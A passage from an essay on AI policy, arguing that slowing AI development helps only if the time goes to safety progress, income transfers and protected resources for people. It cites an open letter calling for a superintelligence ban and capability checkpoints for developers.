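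People are also in a better position to demand such laws early, because they can refuse to cooperate while companies still need their labor and governments depend on their taxes. In the slower case they would hold 43 percent of the supply when the law took effect, compared with 29 percent in the faster one.

The argument works only if someone uses the time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three factors that make AI development safer, which are safety progress, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. A delay without improvement in the first two would only postpone the danger. Likewise, if ten years of slower growth produced no transfer, no protected share of work and no reserved land, people would still be displaced a few years later.

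Alignment research could help in both respects. An AI system that reliably refuses to take land or power from people has a smaller competitive effect on them as it spreads, however capable it is. Alignment would not protect wages, though, since obedient systems can still undercut people.

How a delay ends matters as well as how long it lasts. "An extra year or two" runs out whether or not anyone has finished the work. AI Safety Newsletter describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, with more than 50,000 signatories. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Amodei's checkpoints are similar on a smaller scale, because a developer could not advance a model past a certain level of capability without first showing that the model has specific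 safety properties. Neither proposal makes people's income or resources a condition, although a public whose consent was required could insist on one.
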